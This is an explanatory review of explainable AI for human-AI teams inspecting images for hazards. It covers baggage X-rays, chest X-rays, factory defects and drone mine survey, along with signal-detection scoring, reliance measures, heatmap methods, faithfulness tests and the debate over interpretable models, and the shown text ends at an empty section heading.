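# Explainable AI in human-AI teams that inspect images for hazards

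## How people and AI models inspect images together

Explainable AI is artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation is information shown with the output to account for it. For image models, this is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that mattered most to the output.

People also use such overlays when inspecting images for hazards. Baggage screeners, radiologists, factory inspectors and mine surveyors increasingly inspect images with a model's help, and the person usually makes the final decision. Designers add explanations hoping the person will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether explanations have that effect, and understanding their disagreement requires some knowledge of the inspection work and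 how researchers score it.

### Four settings

At airport checkpoints and some subway entrances, a screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides whether it holds a prohibited item such as a gun or a knife. Detection software is only now arriving there. *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025) reports that airports are increasingly introducing it. The European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of evaluated products (ECAC, 2026) covers two developers, and its earliest entry is dated 7 January 2026.

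*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) covers a medical task, in which radiologists check chest X-rays for lung lesions (patches of abnormal tissue), and a manufacturing task, in which inspectors check products for defects.

In Ukraine, survey teams from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears explosives, fly drones over former front lines and search the photographs for mines and other munitions. According to Htut in *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, the finds help them map the dangerous ground for clearance teams, whose work is much slower.

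Here, "hazard" means whatever the inspector is looking for, including some factory defects that pose little danger.

### Search, then decision

*Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) describes baggage screening as visual search followed by a decision. The screener looks over the image until something seems suspicious, then judges whether it is a prohibited item. Either step can fail. A screener may never look at the corner where a knife lies, or may look straight at the knife and mistake it for a pen. A model that marks a spot on the image shortens the search, but the person still has to judge what is there.

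Several features of X-ray images of bags make hazards hard to find. A gun seen from an odd angle has an unfamiliar outline. Harmless objects can overlap the hazard in the image, and a tightly packed bag contains many other things to look at. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, adds that screeners do not know in advance which forbidden item they are looking for, or whether a bag holds more than one. They have to remember what all the forbidden items look like under X-ray.

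Most images also contain nothing to find. Htut reports that by October 2025 Norwegian People's Aid had run more than a million drone photographs through its detection software and had about 17,600 confirmed finds, or fewer than two per hundred photographs. This rate is rough because the photographs overlap. An inspector who sees nothing suspicious must decide when to stop looking, and nothing in the image shows when to do so.

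Inspecting images for long stretches tires people out. Under the European Commission's aviation security rules (2023), a screener facing an uninterrupted flow of images should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes and then stop for at least 10. But queues create pressure to keep working. The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority aims to have 95% of passengers wait less than 15 minutes, and its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that it has beaten this target at the country's busiest airports. *STING-BEE* (2025), which presents an AI model for baggage X-rays, lists rush-hour distraction, fatigue and overlapping outlines as sources of screening errors.

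### Scoring an inspector

Researchers mostly score this work with signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. A hit is a hazard that the inspector reports, and a miss is a hazard that the inspector does not report. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that is not there, and a correct rejection is a safe image passed as safe. The hit rate is the share of hazardous images that the inspector reports as hazardous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe images reported as hazardous. The same terms apply to a model working alone and to a person and a model working together.

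Misses and false alarms rarely have equally serious consequences. A missed bomb can bring down an aircraft, as Chavaillaz and colleagues note, while a false alarm sends a bag to a slower search by hand or with equipment that detects traces of explosives. In mine survey, though, false alarms can lead surveyors to draw the danger zone too large, which can add months of clearance work.

Prevalence is the share of inspected images that contain a hazard. When prevalence is low, plain accuracy is misleading. If one bag in 100 holds a hazard, an inspector who clears every bag is right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of hazardous images and the share of safe images that the inspector judges correctly. The inspector who clears every bag gets 0% of the hazardous images and 100% of the safe ones right, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected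 from tossing a coin.

Another common measure is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Zhou explains the formula with two overlapping bell curves. One describes the evidence of a hazard that appears by chance in safe images, and the other describes the evidence in those that contain one. The distance between the middles of the two curves is d′. An inspector who cannot tell safe images from images that contain a hazard has a d′ of 0, and a model with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.9.

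Sensitivity is separate from willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose an engineer lowers that model's alarm threshold until it catches 95% of hazards. If the two curves have the same shape, its false-alarm rate rises to 10%, and d′ stays at 2.9. The model reports hazards more readily but is no better at telling them from harmless objects. The same can happen to people. A display that raises their hit rate may only make them more willing to raise an alarm, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate to tell whether sensitivity improved.

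A screener's hit rate is hard to measure at a working airport because real hazards are rare and nobody knows about the ones that screeners miss. Airports therefore insert stored X-ray images of prohibited items into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. The software picks the items and their positions at random, so the combined images vary a lot in difficulty and do not always look real, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

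### What the model shows, and when

The simplest output a model can show is a verdict. In Zhou's simulated checkpoint, one display showed either "Danger" or "Safe", and another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags that the model classified with less confidence. A numerical score gives the same information in finer grades.

Many systems also mark where a suspected object is. Baggage software commonly draws a frame around it. The software that Norwegian People's Aid uses draws a box around each suspected munition, and a person then marks the find as confirmed, suspect or removed. Before the organisation had this software, staff went through the stitched-together aerial picture frame by frame and marked every item by hand. Such a frame or box is a location cue, whether or not it conveys anything about the model's reasons. A heatmap also draws the eye to a place, but it is meant, more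 ambitiously, to show which parts of the image drove the output. Experiments on explanations often compare them with black-box AI, meaning a model that shows its prediction or score without an explanation.

Set-ups also differ in when the person sees the model's output. In some, it is on the screen from the start. In others, the person first records a judgement alone, then sees the output and may revise. Judging first takes longer, but it records the person's unaided answer, which researchers otherwise have to estimate from other images or people.

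### Following and overruling

When a model gives a verdict, it is right or wrong, and the person follows it or overrules it. For a yes-or-no task that makes four cases:

| | Person follows the model | Person overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Correct answer | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct answer |

Calibrated reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls much the same thing "appropriate reliance" and describes it as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

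Being able to tell which of a model's answers are wrong is different from having the right general level of trust in it. A screener who follows the model on every bag never under-relies on it, but repeats all of its mistakes. A screener who becomes more sceptical of every answer catches some of those mistakes, but also rejects some correct answers. To reduce both errors at once, screeners need some way to tell, image by image, when the model is wrong. People hope that explanations will provide this.

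A person who over-relies on the AI may waste a search by accepting a false alarm or let a hazard through by accepting a miss. Chavaillaz and colleagues therefore measure how often people follow the AI's alarms separately from how often they follow its all-clears.

Experiments define over-reliance differently, which makes their figures harder to compare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), where people judge first and then see the model's advice, counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one. It excludes cases where the person was already wrong and the model's wrong output confirmed their answer, which the broader definition in the table includes. The stricter approach yields two measures. Relative AI-reliance is the share of images on which the person switches, out of those where the person starts wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance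 is the share on which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person starts right and the model is wrong.

Good reliance matters because it could lead to complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which requires the team's average error to be strictly lower than both the person's and the model's. Doing better than the unaided person is not enough, since a weak inspector could do that by copying a strong model. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that when there are several categories to choose from, the two may settle on one that neither first proposed. This can rarely happen in yes-or-no inspection, because the person and the model normally keep their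 answer when they agree. Nearly all the possible gain therefore comes from images on which they disagree.

### Ten thousand bags

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 bags hold a hazard, a prevalence of 1%. The model has the 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate used above.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the bag** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Model passes the bag** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
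| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged bags, about 15%, hold a hazard, because hazards are rare. At the 30% prevalence in Zhou's simulation, the same model would flag 3,050 bags, of which 2,700, or 89%, would hold a hazard. A screener would therefore experience its alarms quite differently.

Screeners must check 585 flagged bags to correct the false alarms and 9,415 unflagged bags to find the misses. Roughly one in 940 unflagged bags contains a hazard. At nine seconds an image, the time limit in Zhou's simulation, the flagged bags take about an hour and a half and the unflagged bags about 23 and a half hours. One screener taking the European rest breaks would need about 35 hours for the unflagged bags.

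Some checkpoints may have nobody doing that search. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. For explosive detection systems, which raise their own alarms for explosives, it allows software that detects prohibited items to analyse the images instead, and the screener must then resolve the software's alarms. As of June 2026, CATSA was testing an "image-on-alarm-only" mode at its own facility, in which officers see only the images that trigger an alarm, and was working towards an airport trial. Under such an arrangement, explanations can't help people catch the model's 10 misses, because nobody sees those images.

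Even on the flagged bags, it can be unclear whether the person has improved on the model. Suppose the screener looks only at those 585 bags, correctly clears 400 of the 495 false alarms, and wrongly clears 5 of the 90 hazards. Total errors fall from 505 to 110 and d′ rises from 2.9 to about 3.4, but balanced accuracy falls from 92.5% to 92.0% because the hit rate drops to 85%. An airport might well care most about the five additional missed hazards.

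An explanation would be useful here if it helped the screener clear more of the 495 harmless bags without clearing any of the 90 dangerous ones, or if it helped someone checking the rest find some of the missing 10. Researchers disagree about whether explanations improve people's reliance on a model in this way, both at checkpoints and in the other kinds of inspection.

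## How image explanations are made, and the case that they misrepresent the model

Most image explanations show which parts of an image pushed a model's output up or down. Engineers get this information by reading values from inside the model or by altering the image and running the model again. The result is usually a heatmap, though some explanations use similar past images, named visual features or sentences. Critics argue that many of these explanations misrepresent what the model computed, and how far they are right depends on the method.

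### Heatmaps from inside the network

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most common methods of explaining image models. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps capture complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve their positions.

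Suppose a network gives a bag a score y for the class "gun". Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of y, which is how fast y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid over the image and colour it.

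In symbols:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

A_k(i, j) is the number in cell (i, j) of feature map k, Z is the number of cells in a map, α_k is the weight of map k, and L is the heatmap. If a network had only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values over a pistol grip were 4 and 1, the heatmap's value there would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Over a shoe, values of 0 and 3 would give −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those values probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

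The heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, its grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a bag image 700 pixels wide, each cell would be 50 pixels wide, and a small blade could fit inside one.

For one common network design, the map has an exact relation to the score. Some networks average each feature map over the whole image, multiply the averages by fixed weights w_k, and add a constant b. Their score is therefore

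y = b + (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

The inner sum is the contribution of a single cell, and Grad-CAM displays those contributions, up to a constant factor, with the negative ones removed. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude from this that the map can't independently check the score, because it rearranges evidence that the score already sums up.

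Other gradient methods work pixel by pixel. The simplest shows the gradient of the model's score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, detailed pictures. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, turns it into the real one in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. The values it assigns to the pixels sum to the difference between the model's scores for the real and blank images.

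### Heatmaps from hiding parts of the image

Engineers can also explain a model's output without looking inside the model. They hide part of the image, run the model again and record how much the output changes. The simplest version, occlusion, slides a window across the image and blanks or blurs whatever is under it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into irregular patches, hides many different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest positive weights become the explanation.

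*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks instead. It runs the model on many masked copies of the image, weights each mask by the probability the model gives to the class, and adds the weighted masks together. Masks that leave important regions visible get high weights, so those regions come out bright.

RISE needs a model that gives one score per class. The object detectors that draw frames around suspected items produce many overlapping boxes, each with its own position and scores, and the boxes shift when part of the image is hidden. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method to detectors and called it D-RISE. For each masked image, D-RISE finds the box most similar to the one that needs explaining. Similarity is the product of three numbers:

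similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Class similarity compares the class probabilities for the two boxes, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the new box holds an object of any class. If hiding a region leaves a box with overlap 0.8, class similarity 0.9 and objectness 0.5, the mask's weight is their product, 0.36. The heatmap is again the weighted sum of the masks.

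D-RISE showed that detectors often use evidence outside their bounding boxes. One detector relied on ski poles to report skis, and another used a tap to locate a sink. The method can also explain an object that the detector missed, but someone has to supply the box for that object. It can therefore help an engineer investigating a known miss, but not a screener who has not noticed the hazard.

D-RISE is also slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another on a graphics processor of the time, while screeners in Zhou's simulated checkpoint had nine seconds. Newer chips are faster, but D-RISE must still run the detector thousands of times for each image, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

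### Other kinds of explanation

Factories often have many pictures of good products but few of defects. An anomaly detector learns from the good ones alone. In one common design, a network rebuilds each new image as it would look without faults, and software subtracts the rebuilt image from the real one. In another, software stores numerical descriptions of small patches from images of good products and measures how far each patch of the new image is from its nearest match. Either way, the heatmap shows the size of the deviation at each point.

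An anomaly map can be close to the model's computation, since the overall anomaly score is often just the map's highest value. But the map shows only how unusual each area is, so it can also highlight a harmless smudge. The approach suits identical castings better than luggage, because luggage has no faultless example to compare with.

Explanations can also compare the image with others. A retrieval system shows the past cases that the model represents most similarly to the new one, perhaps with their confirmed diagnoses. A prototype network learns a set of typical image patches, measures how closely parts of the new image resemble them, and computes its output from those similarities. A counterfactual explanation shows an altered version of the image that would have changed the output, such as the same mammogram with a smoother lesion.

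Concept methods explain a model in words that inspectors already know. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and a set of contrasting images. A simple classifier then separates the two sets using the network's internal values, which gives a direction in those values that corresponds to "more spiky". The TCAV score is the share of cases in a class for which a small step in that direction raises the model's score for that class. If it does so for 80 out of 100 malignant nodules, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score describes the model's behaviour over many images, so it is more useful to a hospital auditing a model than to a radiologist reading a single scan.

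Finally, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can write out reasons for its verdict. A written rationale can describe what a heatmap cannot show, such as the shape of an edge or the absence of a finding. It is also the type of explanation least closely tied to the model's computation, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

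Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose a company trains a gun detector on staged images in which the guns always lie in the same brand of suitcase, and the model learns to recognise the suitcase's metal frame. A heatmap that highlights the gun would look convincing but misrepresent the model. A faithful heatmap would highlight the frame, which would look absurd but be more useful to the screener, because it would show that the model can't be relied on with other luggage.

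People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but checking whether it is faithful to the model requires a test, and for years few researchers ran one. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any faithful heatmap method should pass. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until all the weights were random. If a heatmap depends on what the network learned, it should become unrecognisable. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. If its heatmaps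 look the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels, they give no information about how images relate to their correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did a version of Grad-CAM combined with it. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the pattern of positive and negative values in its map was meaningless, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have taken the map for a sound explanation.

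The most popular heatmap method passed the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so the paper did not discredit heatmaps in general, though it became a standard citation against them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questioned the failures, finding that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its modified tests used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided Backpropagation passed these modified tests.

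Other early critics compared heatmaps with experts' markings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. One group of radiologists outlined each finding, and a second group marked the same images as a human benchmark. A method scored a hit when the brightest point of its map fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was still 29% lower than the second group's on average, and 66% lower for lung lesions. The gap was greatest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, as many hazards in a packed bag are.

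The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very accurately, yet its heatmap peaked on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmap misrepresented a model that used the device or correctly showed that the model used something else.

### What newer tests have found

Telling those two faults apart requires a test of faithfulness that doesn't use the experts' outlines. The usual one is the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used for RISE. Software removes parts of the image, starting with those that are brightest on the heatmap, and tracks the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the brightest regions first.

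*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) applied both kinds of measurement to 1,345 mammogram views with cancers. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the highlighted pixels lowered the classifiers' scores more than removing the least highlighted ones, so the maps carried information about the classifiers. But Grad-CAM's peak fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in only 58% of views of ordinary breasts and 44% of views of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Adjusting for differences in the lesions cut that gap from 14 percentage points to about 8, with considerable uncertainty. The classifiers also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the badly placed maps probably reflected classifiers that were using the wrong tissue.

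A better-placed heatmap is not necessarily more faithful to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier to produce heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of heatmaps that peaked on the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. In tests of faithfulness, the new model scored better on insertion, the old model scored better on deletion, and the two tied on a third test.

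The faithfulness tests also have a weakness, because deleting part of an image requires putting something in its place. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a breast MRI model with four kinds of replacement. The model was a vision transformer, which divides images into patches and exchanges information among them, so the fourth option was to exclude the patch from that exchange. The scores below are for two of the better heatmap methods and for deleting patches in random order. Lower scores are better.

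| What replaces the deleted patch | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| The image's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Nothing (patch cut out of the exchange) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, both methods look barely better than chance, probably because the patches disrupt the model's predictions whatever they cover. When patches are cut out of the exchange instead, the advantage over chance is large. The model was weak, with 57% accuracy over three classes, and the ranking might differ for stronger models. Still, a single faithfulness score means little unless its publisher also describes how the deletion worked.

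Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can warn that a particular answer is wrong. They trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test on both models. But on findings that radiologists had also marked, the peak of its heatmap fell in the correct area at best 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

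To measure plausibility, they calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, where any real finding would be. They then measured how well that concentration separated correct alarms from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The convolutional model's maps scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence scored higher at all three sites, at 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. The other model's maps scored close to chance at every site.

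They explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as it does when the alarm is correct. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would look right in such a case, so unfaithful maps are not the only problem. However, concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist could check finer details, such as whether the bright patch sits on a rib or a blood vessel. No radiologists took part, so the study doesn't show how much they would notice.

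### Whether written rationales reflect the computation

There is less evidence on written rationales. Aktas and colleagues warn that a vision-language model may rationalise, giving believable reasons for its verdict that are not how it reached it. They present this as a judgement and report no test of their own.

In principle, a researcher could adapt the deletion test to a written rationale. If the rationale for a gun alarm mentions a barrel and a trigger guard, the researcher can blank them out. If the alarm persists, the model had other grounds that the rationale left out. However, it is harder to decide what to remove, because sentences rarely specify exact pixels. Written reasons can influence the verdict only if the model writes them first, since each new word depends on the earlier ones. Even then, the model may reach its verdict from the image without using them.

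Some developers are trying to link the text more closely to the image. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model with a reward for reasoning that aligns with the model's heatmaps. In deletion and insertion tests on everyday photographs, the heatmaps were at least as faithful as those of earlier methods. These tests show that the highlighted pixels affect the model's response, but not that the sentences give the reasons for it. The brain-tumour result is a reason not to assume that improving one property also improves another.

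### The case for models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make serious decisions should use models whose own workings they can follow instead of trying to explain black boxes.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. The user doesn't know where the explanation is wrong, so if it is wrong in one case in ten, the user has no good reason to trust it in the other nine.

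This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which fit a second, simpler model to imitate the first. It is weaker against Grad-CAM, which uses values from the network itself and, for some network designs, breaks the score down exactly. Rudin also objects that heatmaps leave out too much, because they show where the relevant pixels are but not how the model used them. In Rudin's example, a network's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog. Publications usually print only the heatmap for the correct class, so readers never see that the one for an absurd class would look just as good.

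Critics in medicine have gone further and called explainable AI a false hope for decisions about individual patients. They think that, in these decisions, current methods will not bring the staff trust, transparency or reduced bias that supporters expect. When an explanation highlights a region of a patient's scan, the doctor must still guess what the model found there, and will naturally guess whatever they would have looked for. These critics would rather have developers test models rigorously, including on data from other hospitals, than have regulators demand explanations. Unlike Rudin, they would accept a well-tested black box.

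Whether Rudin's remedy is practical depends largely on how much it reduces accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues, defending Grad-CAM, assumed that simpler models are typically less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data. But that project used tables of records. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks have brought major gains, and claims only that some forms of it come without a loss of accuracy.

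That claim can be tested in mammography. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype network that judges whether a breast mass is malignant from features that radiologists use, above all whether the mass's edge, or margin, is smooth, blurred or spiky. The network compares parts of the new image with learned examples of each kind of margin and calculates its output from the similarities. A radiologist can see which region resembled which example and disagree with the match.

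Barnett and colleagues found that IAIA-BL classified mass margins no less accurately than a black-box network trained on the same data. A companion paper, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), reports that IAIA-BL did as well as or better than VGG-16, a standard black-box network. IAIA-BL's labels also matched the annotating physician's more closely than physicians in earlier studies agreed with one another. In a separate comparison, IAIA-BL scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and radiologists' estimates scored 0.91. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and IAIA-BL could use only the mass's margin.

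In the companion paper, an earlier prototype network, ProtoPNet, relied on areas entirely outside the lesion, just as the black box did. This complicates the case for prototypes, because ProtoPNet's comparisons were visible but not medically sensible. IAIA-BL needed further restrictions to keep it focused on the lesion. The displayed comparisons are also an incomplete explanation for a radiologist, because the network measures similarity with internal numbers, and two patches that are close by that measure may look quite different to a person.

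So interpretability reduced accuracy little or not at all for one well-defined judgement about a lesion that somebody had already found. Finding one of many possible weapons in a crowded bag is a much less constrained task, with no obvious equivalent to radiologists' vocabulary for margins. Rudin's argument gives developers good reason to try building interpretable models for that task, but it doesn't show that these would match the accuracy of current detectors.

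### The reply that a heatmap can help without being faithful

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the maps help inspectors find suspicious objects, which they must do before judging them. For that purpose only the map's placement matters, so a bright patch over a knife shortens the search even if the model raised the alarm for some other reason. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a well-placed map can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, if the model relies on surroundings that usually accompany the target, a faithful map would highlight those surroundings instead of the target.

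This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the heatmap's original purpose, which was to let the inspector see what the model's output was based on and judge whether that basis was sound. A map that only shows where to look can't support that judgement. In the suitcase-frame example, a map that highlighted the gun would speed up the search but hide that the model will fail on other luggage.

An object detector's box is a simpler location cue than a heatmap. It has sharper edges than a Grad-CAM patch and needs no further computation, because the detector already draws it. By comparison, a heatmap that peaks in the right place 44% or 58% of the time is a poor location cue, even if it is faithful to the model.

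The two purposes can also conflict. If a detector recognises skis partly by the ski poles, a heatmap should highlight the poles for an engineer studying the detector, but not for someone looking for the skis. A developer who tunes heatmaps until they highlight the target will please the person searching, but may remove the only visible sign that the model depends on something it shouldn't.

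## The case that explanations let inspectors check the model

A score alone gives an inspector nothing to examine. If a model rates a circuit board 62 out of 100, a factory worker can accept the score, ignore it or inspect the whole board again. If the model also highlights one corner, the worker can look there and see whether a component is missing. People who favour explanations think a human-AI team works because the inspector compares the model's evidence with their own knowledge, accepts the output where the two agree and overrules it where they don't.

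*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* grants that a heatmap adds nothing to the model's predictive power, since the score is the same with or without it, but argues that it makes the prediction accessible to someone who knows the subject. Experts with a heatmap should therefore follow more of the model's correct outputs and overrule more of its wrong ones. The second prediction matters because experts who merely trusted the model more could also follow more of its correct outputs.

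### Checking has to be cheaper than redoing the task

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) propose that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

The main example is a maze. A model reports whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the model also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly and will notice if it crosses a wall. The person then needs to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails, so the team can do better than either member alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person. Many other problems in computer science also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

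A partial check can be enough. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path would still help. But they expect even a complete path to help little if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because it doesn't show that the paths to the other two are longer.

Even in the simple maze, a valid path proves that there is a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a screener can confirm an alarm by looking at the marked knife, but when the model clears a bag there is nothing to mark, and a full check means searching the bag. The person checking must also be able to recognise a right answer. A radiologist can judge whether a highlighted spot is a lesion or a blood vessel, but most people without medical training could not.

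Fok and Weld doubt that heatmaps meet their condition. They list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, but not in the other 24, two of which used maps over images. In all five, the team outperformed both the person and the model. In 21 of the 24, the team did not outperform both. In the other three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

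They give two reasons why highlighting the model's evidence often fails. First, the model can be wrong for a believable reason, so the evidence it highlights looks fine. Chapagai and colleagues found this with false alarms on chest X-rays. Second, the model can be right for a bad reason. The inspector may then reject the correct answer, and even one who doesn't has to inspect the image from scratch.

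On this view, faithfulness matters less than it did to the critics of heatmaps, because even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help with an individual decision unless someone can use it to check the answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a closely related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think people over-rely on models partly because checking takes effort, which people weigh against what they gain by being right. In a hypothetical case, a correct answer is worth 10 points to an inspector, the model is right 90% of the time, and careful inspection is right 97% of the time. Checking only the highlighted spot is as accurate in this case as inspecting everything.

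| Strategy | Expected reward | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Inspect the whole image | 9.7 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Check the highlighted spot | 9.7 | 0.4 | 9.3 |

Without an explanation, the inspector does best to accept the model's answer, errors included. If an explanation allows a check that deducts only 0.4 points, checking becomes the better choice. If the check deducted 0.8 points, accepting the answer would again be best. If a correct answer were worth 30 points, even inspecting the whole image would be better than accepting, at 27.6 points against 27.0.

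Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not affect over-reliance. On harder ones, people with explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. The researchers suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of those earlier experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they had to estimate and add up.

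These experiments support the theory for tasks where checking gives a definite answer. Looking at a highlighted patch of lung doesn't give a definite answer, because the radiologist must still interpret the patch. Researchers have to study inspection itself to find out whether inspectors can use heatmaps to check the model.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

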